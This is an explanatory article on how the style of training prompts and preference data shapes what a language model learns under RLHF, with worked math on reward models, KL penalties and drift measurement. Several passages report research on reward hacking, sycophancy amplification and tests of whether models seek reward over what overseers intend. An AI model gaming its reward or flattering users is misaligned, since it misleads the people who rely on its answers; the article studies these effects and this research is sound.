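# How the style of training prompts and responses changes what a language model learns in RLHF

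## How RLHF turns prompts and scores into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people rate highly. People compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method suits qualities such as tact or clarity, which most people can recognise when comparing two answers but find hard to define. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to general instruction-following in 2022 with InstructGPT, and trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

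The score covers the whole answer, including its form. A model can give the same advice in one plain sentence or under four headings with bullet points, and the two versions may well score differently. Researchers study this with *stylistic perturbations*, which are controlled changes to the form of a prompt or response, intended to leave its content alone. The effect of such a change on the finished model depends a good deal on where in the pipeline it enters.

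A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and training changes those probabilities.

The recipe that later work treats as standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper. It has three training stages, each with its own data:

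| Stage | Training prompts | Who writes the responses | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | hired labellers | the responses |
| Reward model | 33,000 | language models | rankings of the responses |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,000 | the policy, during training | no labels |

### Supervised fine-tuning

A model pretrained on internet text continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the same next-token training on good answers written by people. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to produce the response rather than the prompt.

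The request "How can I improve my sleep quality?" can serve as an example throughout. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) pairs it with two answers. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The other is a page of Markdown, the markup that chat programs turn into headings, bold text and lists. If the labellers' demonstrations are mostly plain prose, the fine-tuned model will give plain answers a high probability and formatted ones a low but rarely zero probability.

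Reinforcement learning starts from the fine-tuned model. A frozen copy of that model becomes the *reference policy*, and the later stages measure how far the policy being trained has moved from it.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Next, people compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 *preference pairs*, in which one response to the prompt is labelled chosen and the other rejected. Most of the responses came from the fine-tuned model.

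A preference label records which response a labeller chose, but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The labeller preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also much longer, hedged and written in full sentences. The label does not show which of these qualities led to the choice. Labels are also noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

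A *reward model* turns such pairs into a scorer. Developers take a language model, remove its final layer and put in its place one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. To connect scores with human choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

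Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score and $\phi$ the adjustable numbers inside that model. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training lowers the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

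where $D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The loss is large when the rejected response scores higher and shrinks as the chosen one pulls ahead.

Training depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding five points to every response to that prompt changes nothing. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features the network extracts from the text, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. A feature equally present in both cancels out, while one that appears more often in chosen responses tends to gain a positive weight, whether that feature is accuracy or bold text.

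When trained on some groups of labellers, InstructGPT's reward models predicted those groups' preferences 72.4% of the time and a held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

### PPO on a prompt pool

The reinforcement learning stage adjusts the policy to raise its scores without letting it stray too far from the reference policy. In symbols, training seeks the policy $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

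$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. $D$ is the *prompt pool*, the set of prompts from which training draws, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the policy itself writes the response $y$. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty subtracts about $2.3\beta$ from the reward for a response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference policy would.

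*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that InstructGPT used to pursue this objective. It works in repeated rounds, each with four operations.

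In the sampling step, the program draws a batch of prompts from the pool, and the policy writes a response to each. The policy might answer the sleep question with a plain sentence one time and a bulleted list another.

*Score.* The reward model gives each finished response a number, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.

*Compute the advantage.* Another network, called the value model or critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward. Suppose the critic's estimate for the sleep question is 1.0, the plain answer scores 0.8 and the bulleted answer scores 1.4. Without the penalty, their advantages are −0.2 and +0.4.

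*Update, with a clip.* The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

for each token $t$. $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a typical value, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by a fifth. After a few such updates, commonly between one and four, the program discards the batch and the policy writes new responses.

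The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but these moves can add up over the many batches in a run. The KL penalty therefore lowers the reward as the policy's total distance from the reference policy grows.

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that PPO training requires holding four models at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference policy. The PPO dataset contains only prompts, and the current policy generates every response. An experimenter who wants to change response style therefore has no responses in the dataset to restyle and has to make the change somewhere else.

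### Where a change of style can enter

Response style can enter RLHF through the preference pairs, the model PPO starts from, or the reward signal, and the style of requests can enter through the prompt pool.

Changing the style of preference pairs affects the policy through the reward model, which learns to score the changed feature higher or lower. Changing the style of the starting model, for example by fine-tuning it on heavily formatted demonstrations, has a more direct effect, because PPO can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes. It usually changes the reference policy too, in which case the KL penalty discourages the policy from returning to plain prose.

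The reward can depend on a response's form even when developers leave the preference data unchanged. Developers commonly cap response length and, as Lambert describes, penalize any response that reaches the cap before finishing. Some replace the reward model with a language model that judges responses, so the judge's written instructions also affect the reward. One widely used set of these includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict.

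The style of the prompts in the pool can affect both the policy's responses and the reward model's scores. If the sleep request is written as "how do i sleep better lol", the policy may already answer more casually. The scores may also change because the reward model receives the prompt along with the response, particularly if few of its training prompts looked like this one. The remaining steps of the round are the same as before.

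A uniform shift in scores would make no difference in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If the slang lowers the score of every possible answer by half a point, the optimal policy does not change, and a well-trained critic predicts scores half a point lower. The slang affects training only if it changes which answers score better than others or which answers the policy tries. The effect may then spread to other requests, since one set of weights produces the answers to all prompts. Researchers use *drift* to mean any resulting difference from a policy trained the same way on the unaltered requests.

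An experimenter can also leave the request plain and edit a chosen response. Suppose two labelled answers to the sleep question are both in plain prose, and the chosen one gives better advice. The experimenter puts its key phrases in bold and breaks it into bullets, without changing the advice or the label. Before the edit, formatting cancelled out of the Bradley–Terry comparison. After it, formatting differs between the answers, and the reward model can learn to attribute part of the preference to the bullets instead of the advice. One such pair among tens of thousands would have little effect. If a sizeable share of the chosen responses are edited this way, the reward model will tend to score bulleted answers higher on other subjects too. The policy is never given the edited sleep answer, but when it later happens to write a bulleted answer about, say, tax returns, that answer gets a larger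 advantage and bullets become more likely.

### DPO and best-of-N

Much of the evidence on style comes from procedures simpler than PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It starts from the same objective and reaches the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

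This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward model's score replaced by $s_\theta(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio measures how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy does. Each update pushes the policy towards the chosen text and away from the rejected text, and pushes harder when the rejected text still has the higher $s_\theta$. In practice, the probabilities of both texts often fall, but the rejected text's probability falls further.

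Style affects training very differently under DPO than under PPO. In DPO, the restyled sleep answer is itself training text, so its bullets directly affect the policy's probabilities. That text may also come from other models. Lambert reports that the preference data for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion. Any consistent formatting difference between the two Qwen models therefore enters the data along with the difference in quality.

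In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The policy's weights don't change. Best-of-N therefore takes little compute and can show which style a reward model scores highest, but it cannot show how a policy changes over thousands of updates.

### How widely PPO is used in 2026

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO with a learned critic had been the dominant approach, but that recent work favours methods without a critic, notably Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval* (July 2026) calls GRPO and its variants a new mainstream. In GRPO, the policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's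 average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This saves the computation a value model would need.

GRPO is closer to PPO than the change of name suggests, because it keeps PPO's clipped update. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) still presents PPO's clipped objective as the one that modern pipelines adopt. Liu and colleagues still list PPO among the most widely adopted methods in RLHF proper, where a reward model supplies the score. Much of GRPO's popularity comes from training on mathematics and similar tasks, where an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model. According to Lambert, many developers switch off the KL penalty for these tasks.

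None of these works reports how many models use each algorithm, and the leading companies do not publish full recipes. The open recipes combine methods. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ones, and several large models of 2026 add a stage that merges separately trained specialist models into one. GRPO, like PPO, takes only prompts from its dataset and has the policy generate the responses, so a change of style can affect it by the same four routes.

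## Why a small stylistic advantage grows during training

### How bullets earn reward from good advice

A reward model can learn to favour bullets even if labellers judge only whether the advice is sound, because preference labels do not include the reasons for each choice. This can happen whenever the models that give sound advice also tend to use bullets.

The weight a reward model puts on bullets depends on how accurately it measures the soundness of the advice. In the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe, a feature that measured soundness perfectly would explain the labellers' choices by itself. Given enough pairs in which sound advice came without bullets, the weight on bullets would fall to about zero. Real reward models measure soundness imperfectly but detect bullets easily, so the weight on bullets reflects some of the soundness that the model failed to measure.

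Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model can detect only bullets and is trained on pairs in which the bulleted answer beat the plain one 64.8% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores equals the log of the odds that the bulleted one wins, so training settles on a gap of $\log(0.648/0.352) = 0.61$. Labellers with a slight preference for bullets could produce the same win rate and gap as labellers who chose those answers for other reasons, so the score alone isn't enough to determine why the bulleted answers won.

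In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call such traits "survivor features". They hypothesize that a single score cannot capture everything people value in an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, so easily detected traits that correlate with approval influence the score too much. The policy then moves towards these traits because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

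### The optimum of the penalised objective

A gap of 0.61 is modest. Its effect on the policy depends on the KL penalty, and for an idealised policy the effect has an exact formula. Take a single prompt $x$ and define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy takes each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it into the objective from the PPO stage gives

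$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy being trained. The KL divergence on the right is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Now consider a stylistic feature such as bullets, which appears in a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses to this prompt. Assume that the feature adds a constant $d$ to the score and that bulleted and plain responses are otherwise alike, in the sense that the rest of the score has the same distribution in both groups. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives

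$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{d/\beta}$. If bullets appear in 20% of responses, their odds are 0.25. With $d = 0.61$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{6.1}$, or about 446. This raises the odds to 111 and the share of responses with bullets to about 99%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier is only 3.4 and the share rises to about 46%.

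| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share, starting from 20% | Share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 32% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 46% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 446 | 99% | 82% |

At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is 1.84, the odds of a bulleted answer winning a comparison (0.648 to 0.352). At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 1.84 raised to the tenth power. A style that wins fewer than two out of three comparisons can therefore end up in nearly every answer.

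The KL penalty fails to prevent a style from spreading when the penalty is smaller than the reward gained. Raising the share of responses with bullets from 20% to 99% adds about 0.48 to the average reward and about 1.55 to the KL divergence. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence, so it grows by 0.15 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 0.77 when $\beta$ is 0.5. The added reward exceeds the added penalty only when $\beta$ is 0.1.

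These figures hold only for the idealised policy. They also depend on the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The same $\beta$ of 0.1 may therefore allow much more drift in one project than in another.

### When the advantage varies from answer to answer

Bullets probably help a list of travel documents more than a note of condolence, and even on one prompt they will suit some answers better than others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption of a constant gap. They study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorems cover any measurable behaviour, including formatting.

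The change in a behaviour's average from the reference policy to the optimal policy equals the behaviour's covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, divided by $Z(x)$. A feature that is either present or absent therefore becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses that have it than among those that lack it.

When the penalty is strong, the comparison is close to one between average rewards, but when it is weak, a few exceptionally high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every plain answer scores 1.0, while 90% of bulleted answers score 0.5 and the other 10% score 2.0. Bulleted answers then average only 0.65. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of bullets fall by about a fifth, as the averages would suggest. At $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of more than 2,000, because the exponential gives enormous weight to the rare answers that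 score 2.0. A test that measures only the average effect of bullets on the score could therefore predict the wrong direction of drift for a lightly penalised policy.

The size of the change also depends on how often the reference policy's responses already have the feature. Shapira and colleagues show that it scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses with the feature. This product is largest when half the responses have the feature and close to zero when almost all or almost none do. A model that confidently corrects a false belief, whoever states it, therefore has little room to become sycophantic. A model that almost never uses bullets for a condolence note will change little on that prompt unless the penalty is weak enough for training to magnify a tiny starting share.

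Best-of-N sampling similarly amplifies a favored style, but only up to a limit set by N and the style's original frequency. Suppose 20% of samples are bulleted and bulleted answers always outscore plain ones. The best of N samples is then bulleted unless all N are plain, so the share of bulleted answers among those selected is $1 - 0.8^N$, or 59% for four samples and 97% for sixteen.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the labels. Under Bradley–Terry and similar models of choice, one measure of labellers' bias towards agreement determines whether the learned reward favours agreement over correction. In computational experiments across several models, datasets and ways of injecting bias, such gaps were common, and their sign predicted which way behaviour moved. These results support the theory for agreement, which is a matter of content. Testing whether it also holds for bold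 text and bullets would require training runs that restyle responses and measure the amplification directly.

### Sudden jumps and steep slopes

In the formulas so far, a slightly larger gap gives a slightly larger share. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that behaviour can instead jump. If two kinds of response tie for the highest reward, any mixture of the two is optimal. An arbitrarily small bonus for one kind breaks the tie and makes only that kind optimal.

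A small change in the reward produces only a small change in the value of each action, at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. The set of best actions is less stable, because an action tied for first place can drop out after a tiny change. Xu uses this to explain several failures, including sudden shifts into a sycophantic tone and failures to follow a requested format when the reward depends only on correctness. Developers can also use such ties deliberately, since a small bonus for correct formatting may be enough to break a tie in favor of the requested format.

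Xu assumes that the sets of situations and actions are compact (roughly, closed and bounded), that the reward is continuous, and that the policy exactly maximizes the reward. The first two assumptions are easy to meet for text of limited length, because there are finitely many possible responses. The third is much harder to meet, and RLHF with a KL penalty does not aim to maximize the reward alone.

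Xu proves that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, removes the jumps but lowers the reward somewhat. The KL penalty also removes them, as the odds formula shows. Suppose bulleted and plain answers earn the same reward, and then an adjustment to the reward model gives bulleted answers an extra 0.01. Without a penalty, the optimal policy uses bullets 100% of the time. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 20%, the share of bulleted answers rises to just under 22%.

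With a KL penalty, the share of responses with the feature, $p^*$, changes smoothly with reward. It changes by $p^*(1-p^*)/\beta$ per unit of reward, which is at most $1/(4\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward can move the share by up to about 25 percentage points. As $\beta$ approaches zero, even a tiny difference in reward can move the share from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Xu's result is therefore most relevant to runs without a KL penalty, although even those usually stop before reaching the exact optimum.

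### How far an unfinished run gets

Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the KL-penalised optimum only when it runs close to convergence with a sufficiently expressive model. Most runs end earlier, so the resulting policy depends on the course of training as well as on the optimum.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the path with an equation that George Price developed to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let $s(x,y)$ be 1 if a response has bullets and 0 otherwise. Let $\omega(x,y)$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the share of bulleted responses over the update is then

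$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training, such as patterns in a model's internal activity. That term is zero for bullets, because a bulleted answer counts as bulleted whichever version of the model wrote it.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for PPO, GRPO or any other update, unless the update makes a previously impossible response possible. It shows that bullets can become more common even if the reward does not score them directly, provided that the responses training makes more likely tend to contain them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. The equation does not explain why updates favour bulleted responses.

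One experiment illustrated this effect by using GRPO to train a small artificial policy on 512 prompts, with 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality and not on the trait. Under the same reward rule, the trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and rarer when it accompanied poor quality. A trait could not become more common if none of the possible actions displayed it, however strongly it might have correlated with quality.

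*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also predicts how fast a behaviour grows under GRPO. It models this growth as the behaviour's frequency in the policy's samples multiplied by the average advantage it earns. If a behaviour has prevalence $p$ and a fixed advantage over the alternative, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. With one learning constant fitted on a single run, the report's equation for reward predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

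At the optimum, a given reward gap multiplies the odds of every feature by the same factor, whether it began at 1% or 20%. Early in a run, however, the log-odds of a feature at 1% rise about sixteen times more slowly than those of a feature at 20% with the same reward gap. A run that stops early will therefore tend to amplify features that were already common in the starting model and leave rare ones nearly unchanged. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this pattern as "rich-get-richer", with the outcome depending on which strategies the model has when reinforcement learning begins. The formatting of the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning could therefore matter a great deal, even if later training never changes the reward for formatting.

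### What changing the prompt pool can do

With a fixed reward and a fully flexible policy, the mix of slang and formal prompts in the pool does not change the best policy for any prompt in it. The objective is an average over the pool, and each prompt contributes a term that depends only on the probabilities of answers to that prompt. Making slang prompts nine times as common gives their terms more weight, but multiplying a term by a positive number does not change which policy maximizes it. Prompts outside the pool contribute no term, so a fully flexible policy would keep answering them as the reference policy does.

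Any drift that follows from reweighting the pool must therefore come from the policy's limited flexibility or from training that stops early.

A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes answers to slang prompts more casual may also make answers to formal prompts more casual. If shared weights cause the drift, it should appear in answers to formal test prompts whose wording neither run altered, and be larger for prompts that resemble the altered ones.

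Soubki and colleagues tested a change in prompt content rather than style. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint suggesting an answer. Between runs they varied only how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90%, and they also ran a control without hints. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Varying the hints' accuracy therefore changed the mix of prompts with correct and incorrect hints, but not the best answer to any prompt.

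After 100 updates, the researchers measured how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every incorrect hint. A fully flexible policy could have learned to follow good hints and reject bad ones, but the small model apparently learned to copy hints whether or not they were right, which earned high reward on average. The experiment used GRPO and a model with half a billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller in models that can do the arithmetic reliably.

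Sharing can also limit the spread of a behaviour. When a training prompt openly requests an unwanted behaviour, the model may learn to tie the behaviour's success to that request, which keeps it from becoming a general habit. This is one explanation of why "inoculation prompts" work.

Two policies can also differ because training stopped too early. If slang prompts make up 90% of one pool and 10% of another, the policies will have trained on very different amounts of each kind of prompt by the time training stops. If this is the cause, training both for longer with the same reward model and the same $\beta$ should bring them closer together. A difference that persists or widens would suggest that shared weights are the cause instead. The hint experiment's hundred updates are too few to distinguish these explanations.

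Rewording prompts, as opposed to changing how often each appears, can cause drift in two further ways.

The reward model may score a feature differently after the rewording. If slang in the prompt lowers the advantage of bullets from 0.61 to 0.3, the optimal share of bulleted answers at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 99% to 83%. An experimenter can check for this without training anything, by scoring the same bulleted and plain answers under both versions of the prompt. A stronger check is to train the policy on the slang prompts while the reward model scores its answers against the original wording, which should remove any drift that comes from the reward model.

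The policy may also mirror the style of the request. Suppose the reference policy uses bullets in 20% of its answers to formal prompts but in only 5% of its answers to slang. With $d = 0.61$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal shares are 46% and 15%. Training raises both shares, but the odds of bullets remain 4.75 times as high for formal prompts as for slang. If mirroring is the cause, the difference should therefore exist before reinforcement learning begins, and the odds ratio should stay constant during training. There should also be no drift on formal test prompts, unless it spreads to them through shared weights.

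### Which habits a varied prompt pool favours

Because the weights are shared, the variety of the pool also matters. *Physics of RL*, a post that reasons from a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about how to obtain reward, rather than just behaving in a way that happens to earn it. In the toy model, a strategy that is very rare at the start can still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The diversity needed is roughly a straight line when plotted against the strategy's starting probability on logarithmic axes. Each time the starting probability falls by a given factor, the diversity needed therefore rises by a roughly constant factor.

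A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect, and why it might apply to style. Suppose bold text adds 0.1 to the score of an answer on any subject, while a certain layout for tax calculations adds 0.5 but only on tax questions. If the whole pool consists of tax questions, the tax layout has five times the advantage of bold text. If only 1% of the pool is tax questions, the layout's average advantage falls to 0.005, and that of bold text is twenty times larger. If both habits are equally common in the policy at the start, updates from the varied pool will strengthen bold text far more. Almost any answer can include formatting such as bold text, whereas most improvements in content help with only a few subjects.

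The calculation holds only if one set of weights serves the whole pool and the run is too short for the model to master each subject separately. If a fully flexible policy reached its optimum, the tax method would become more common than bold text on tax questions, no matter how few tax questions the pool contained.

Checking such arguments on real training runs requires measuring the pressures involved. Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a framework for this, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning as quantities that researchers can compare and test.

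There is little evidence that variety favours reward-seeking in real models. Apollo Research and OpenAI had devised a test for reward-seeking that uses synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader and some other authority want different things, then checks which of them the model tries to please. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. It did not find the increase in reward-seeking that the original work had found. This is evidence against reward-seeking being an inevitable product of such training. It is weaker evidence about variety, because it compared checkpoints of one model rather than narrow and varied prompt pools. A direct test for style would train two policies with the same reward model and the same number of updates,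 one on a single subject and the other on many, and compare how much bold text each uses on the subject they share.

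## Measuring drift against a clean-trained baseline

### Three baselines

RLHF can change a model's style even when the style of the training data hasn't been altered. Comparing a model before and after RLHF therefore mixes the effect of stylistic changes to the data with the effect of ordinary training.

Suppose a starting model uses bulleted lists in 12% of its answers to 500 formally worded test requests. A PPO run on ordinary prompts raises the share to 20%. A second run, identical except that its training prompts are rewritten in slang, raises the share to 45% on the same requests. Ordinary RLHF accounts for 8 points of the second run's 33-point increase, and the drift is the other 25 points, which come from the slang.

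| Baseline for the slang-trained policy | Shares compared | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| The model before RL | 45% and 12% | the slang and ordinary RLHF together |
| A clean-trained twin | 45% and 20% | the slang, plus chance differences between runs |
| The same policy, asked in slang | 45% and 48% | the effect of slang in the request on a finished policy |

Using the model before RL as the baseline requires no extra training. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this baseline for four small models that they trained further on mathematics and coding. Supervised fine-tuning moved measures such as refusal and truthfulness by 5.0 points on average, and GRPO by 1.5. These averages show which method shifted the measures more, but not which property of the training data caused a shift.

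A baseline trained on clean prompts can show how much drift the prompt style caused if both runs use the same starting model, reward model, $\beta$, number of updates and sampling settings. If the experimenter restyles preference pairs instead of prompts, the clean run needs its own reward model, trained on the unedited pairs.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used twins of this kind. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The models trained on correct advice showed how much any medical fine-tuning would change behaviour, and harmful advice changed it far more. A slang experiment could add a similar control by training another twin on prompts that the same rewriting program has rephrased in formal English. Otherwise, errors introduced by the rewriting could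 be mistaken for an effect of slang.

The third comparison needs only one trained policy, sampled with and without the condition being tested, as OpenAI has done with and without a prompt. In the example, this comparison shows a gap of 3 points but not the 25 points that training added. It can also reveal effects that a comparison of twins misses. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, and its answers looked like those of the correct-advice twin. When he switched the reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily with the share of harmful advice. Kaplan changed content, through supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about style under PPO, but the same design would work there.

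The same reward gap can change the rates of a rare feature and a common one by very different numbers of percentage points, so reports of drift should give the feature's rate in both the baseline and the model compared with it, along with the difference.

### Counting features and comparing distributions

The *bias rate* is the share of a policy's responses that show a given feature. It is easy to compute and repeat, since a short program can count features such as bullets. But the result depends on the counting rule. A rule that checks for at least one bullet counts a two-item list and a page of nested lists the same way. Longer answers also have more places for bold text, so the rate for bold may rise only because answers have become longer. The measure also misses any habit that nobody thought to count.

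Averaging signed changes over many features can also hide drift, because increases and decreases cancel out. In the experiments of Elcock and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning raised 28 of 60 scores and lowered 30, with individual changes from −26.0 to +18.4 points, most of which a signed average would have hidden.

Researchers can instead compare how a feature is distributed across two sets of responses. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

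$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It is zero when the distributions match and, with logarithms to base 2, never exceeds 1.

One experiment applied this measure to copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with DPO on the preferences of raters from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. Each copy was trained on about 600 preference pairs from one country, taken from neutral conversations in PRISM. A comparison of 150 responses from the US-trained model with 140 from the UK-trained model on 22 features, such as word count and punctuation, found an average divergence of 0.1474. Only three features differed reliably. The US-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK-trained model used more question marks. A classifier given all 22 features identified the training country correctly 52.7%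 of the time, barely better than chance.

Opinions did not transfer reliably. On survey questions about politics and values, none of the four models matched its own country's answers better than other countries' answers by more than chance could explain.

Even the stylistic difference is probably smaller than the measured divergence of 0.1474, because the researchers sorted each feature into 50 bins, and two samples from a single policy would not fill those bins identically. If about 145 responses per model spread evenly over the bins, chance alone would give a divergence of roughly 0.1, or less for features that cluster in fewer bins. The experiment also compared the national models with each other, not with an otherwise identical model trained on raters from all four countries. Both the conversations and the raters differed between countries, so the perturbation was not purely stylistic.

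The KL divergence between two policies covers every change in their responses, including those nobody thought to count. A rise in bullets from 20% to 45% implies a divergence of at least

$$0.45\log\frac{0.45}{0.20} + 0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.80} \approx 0.16$$

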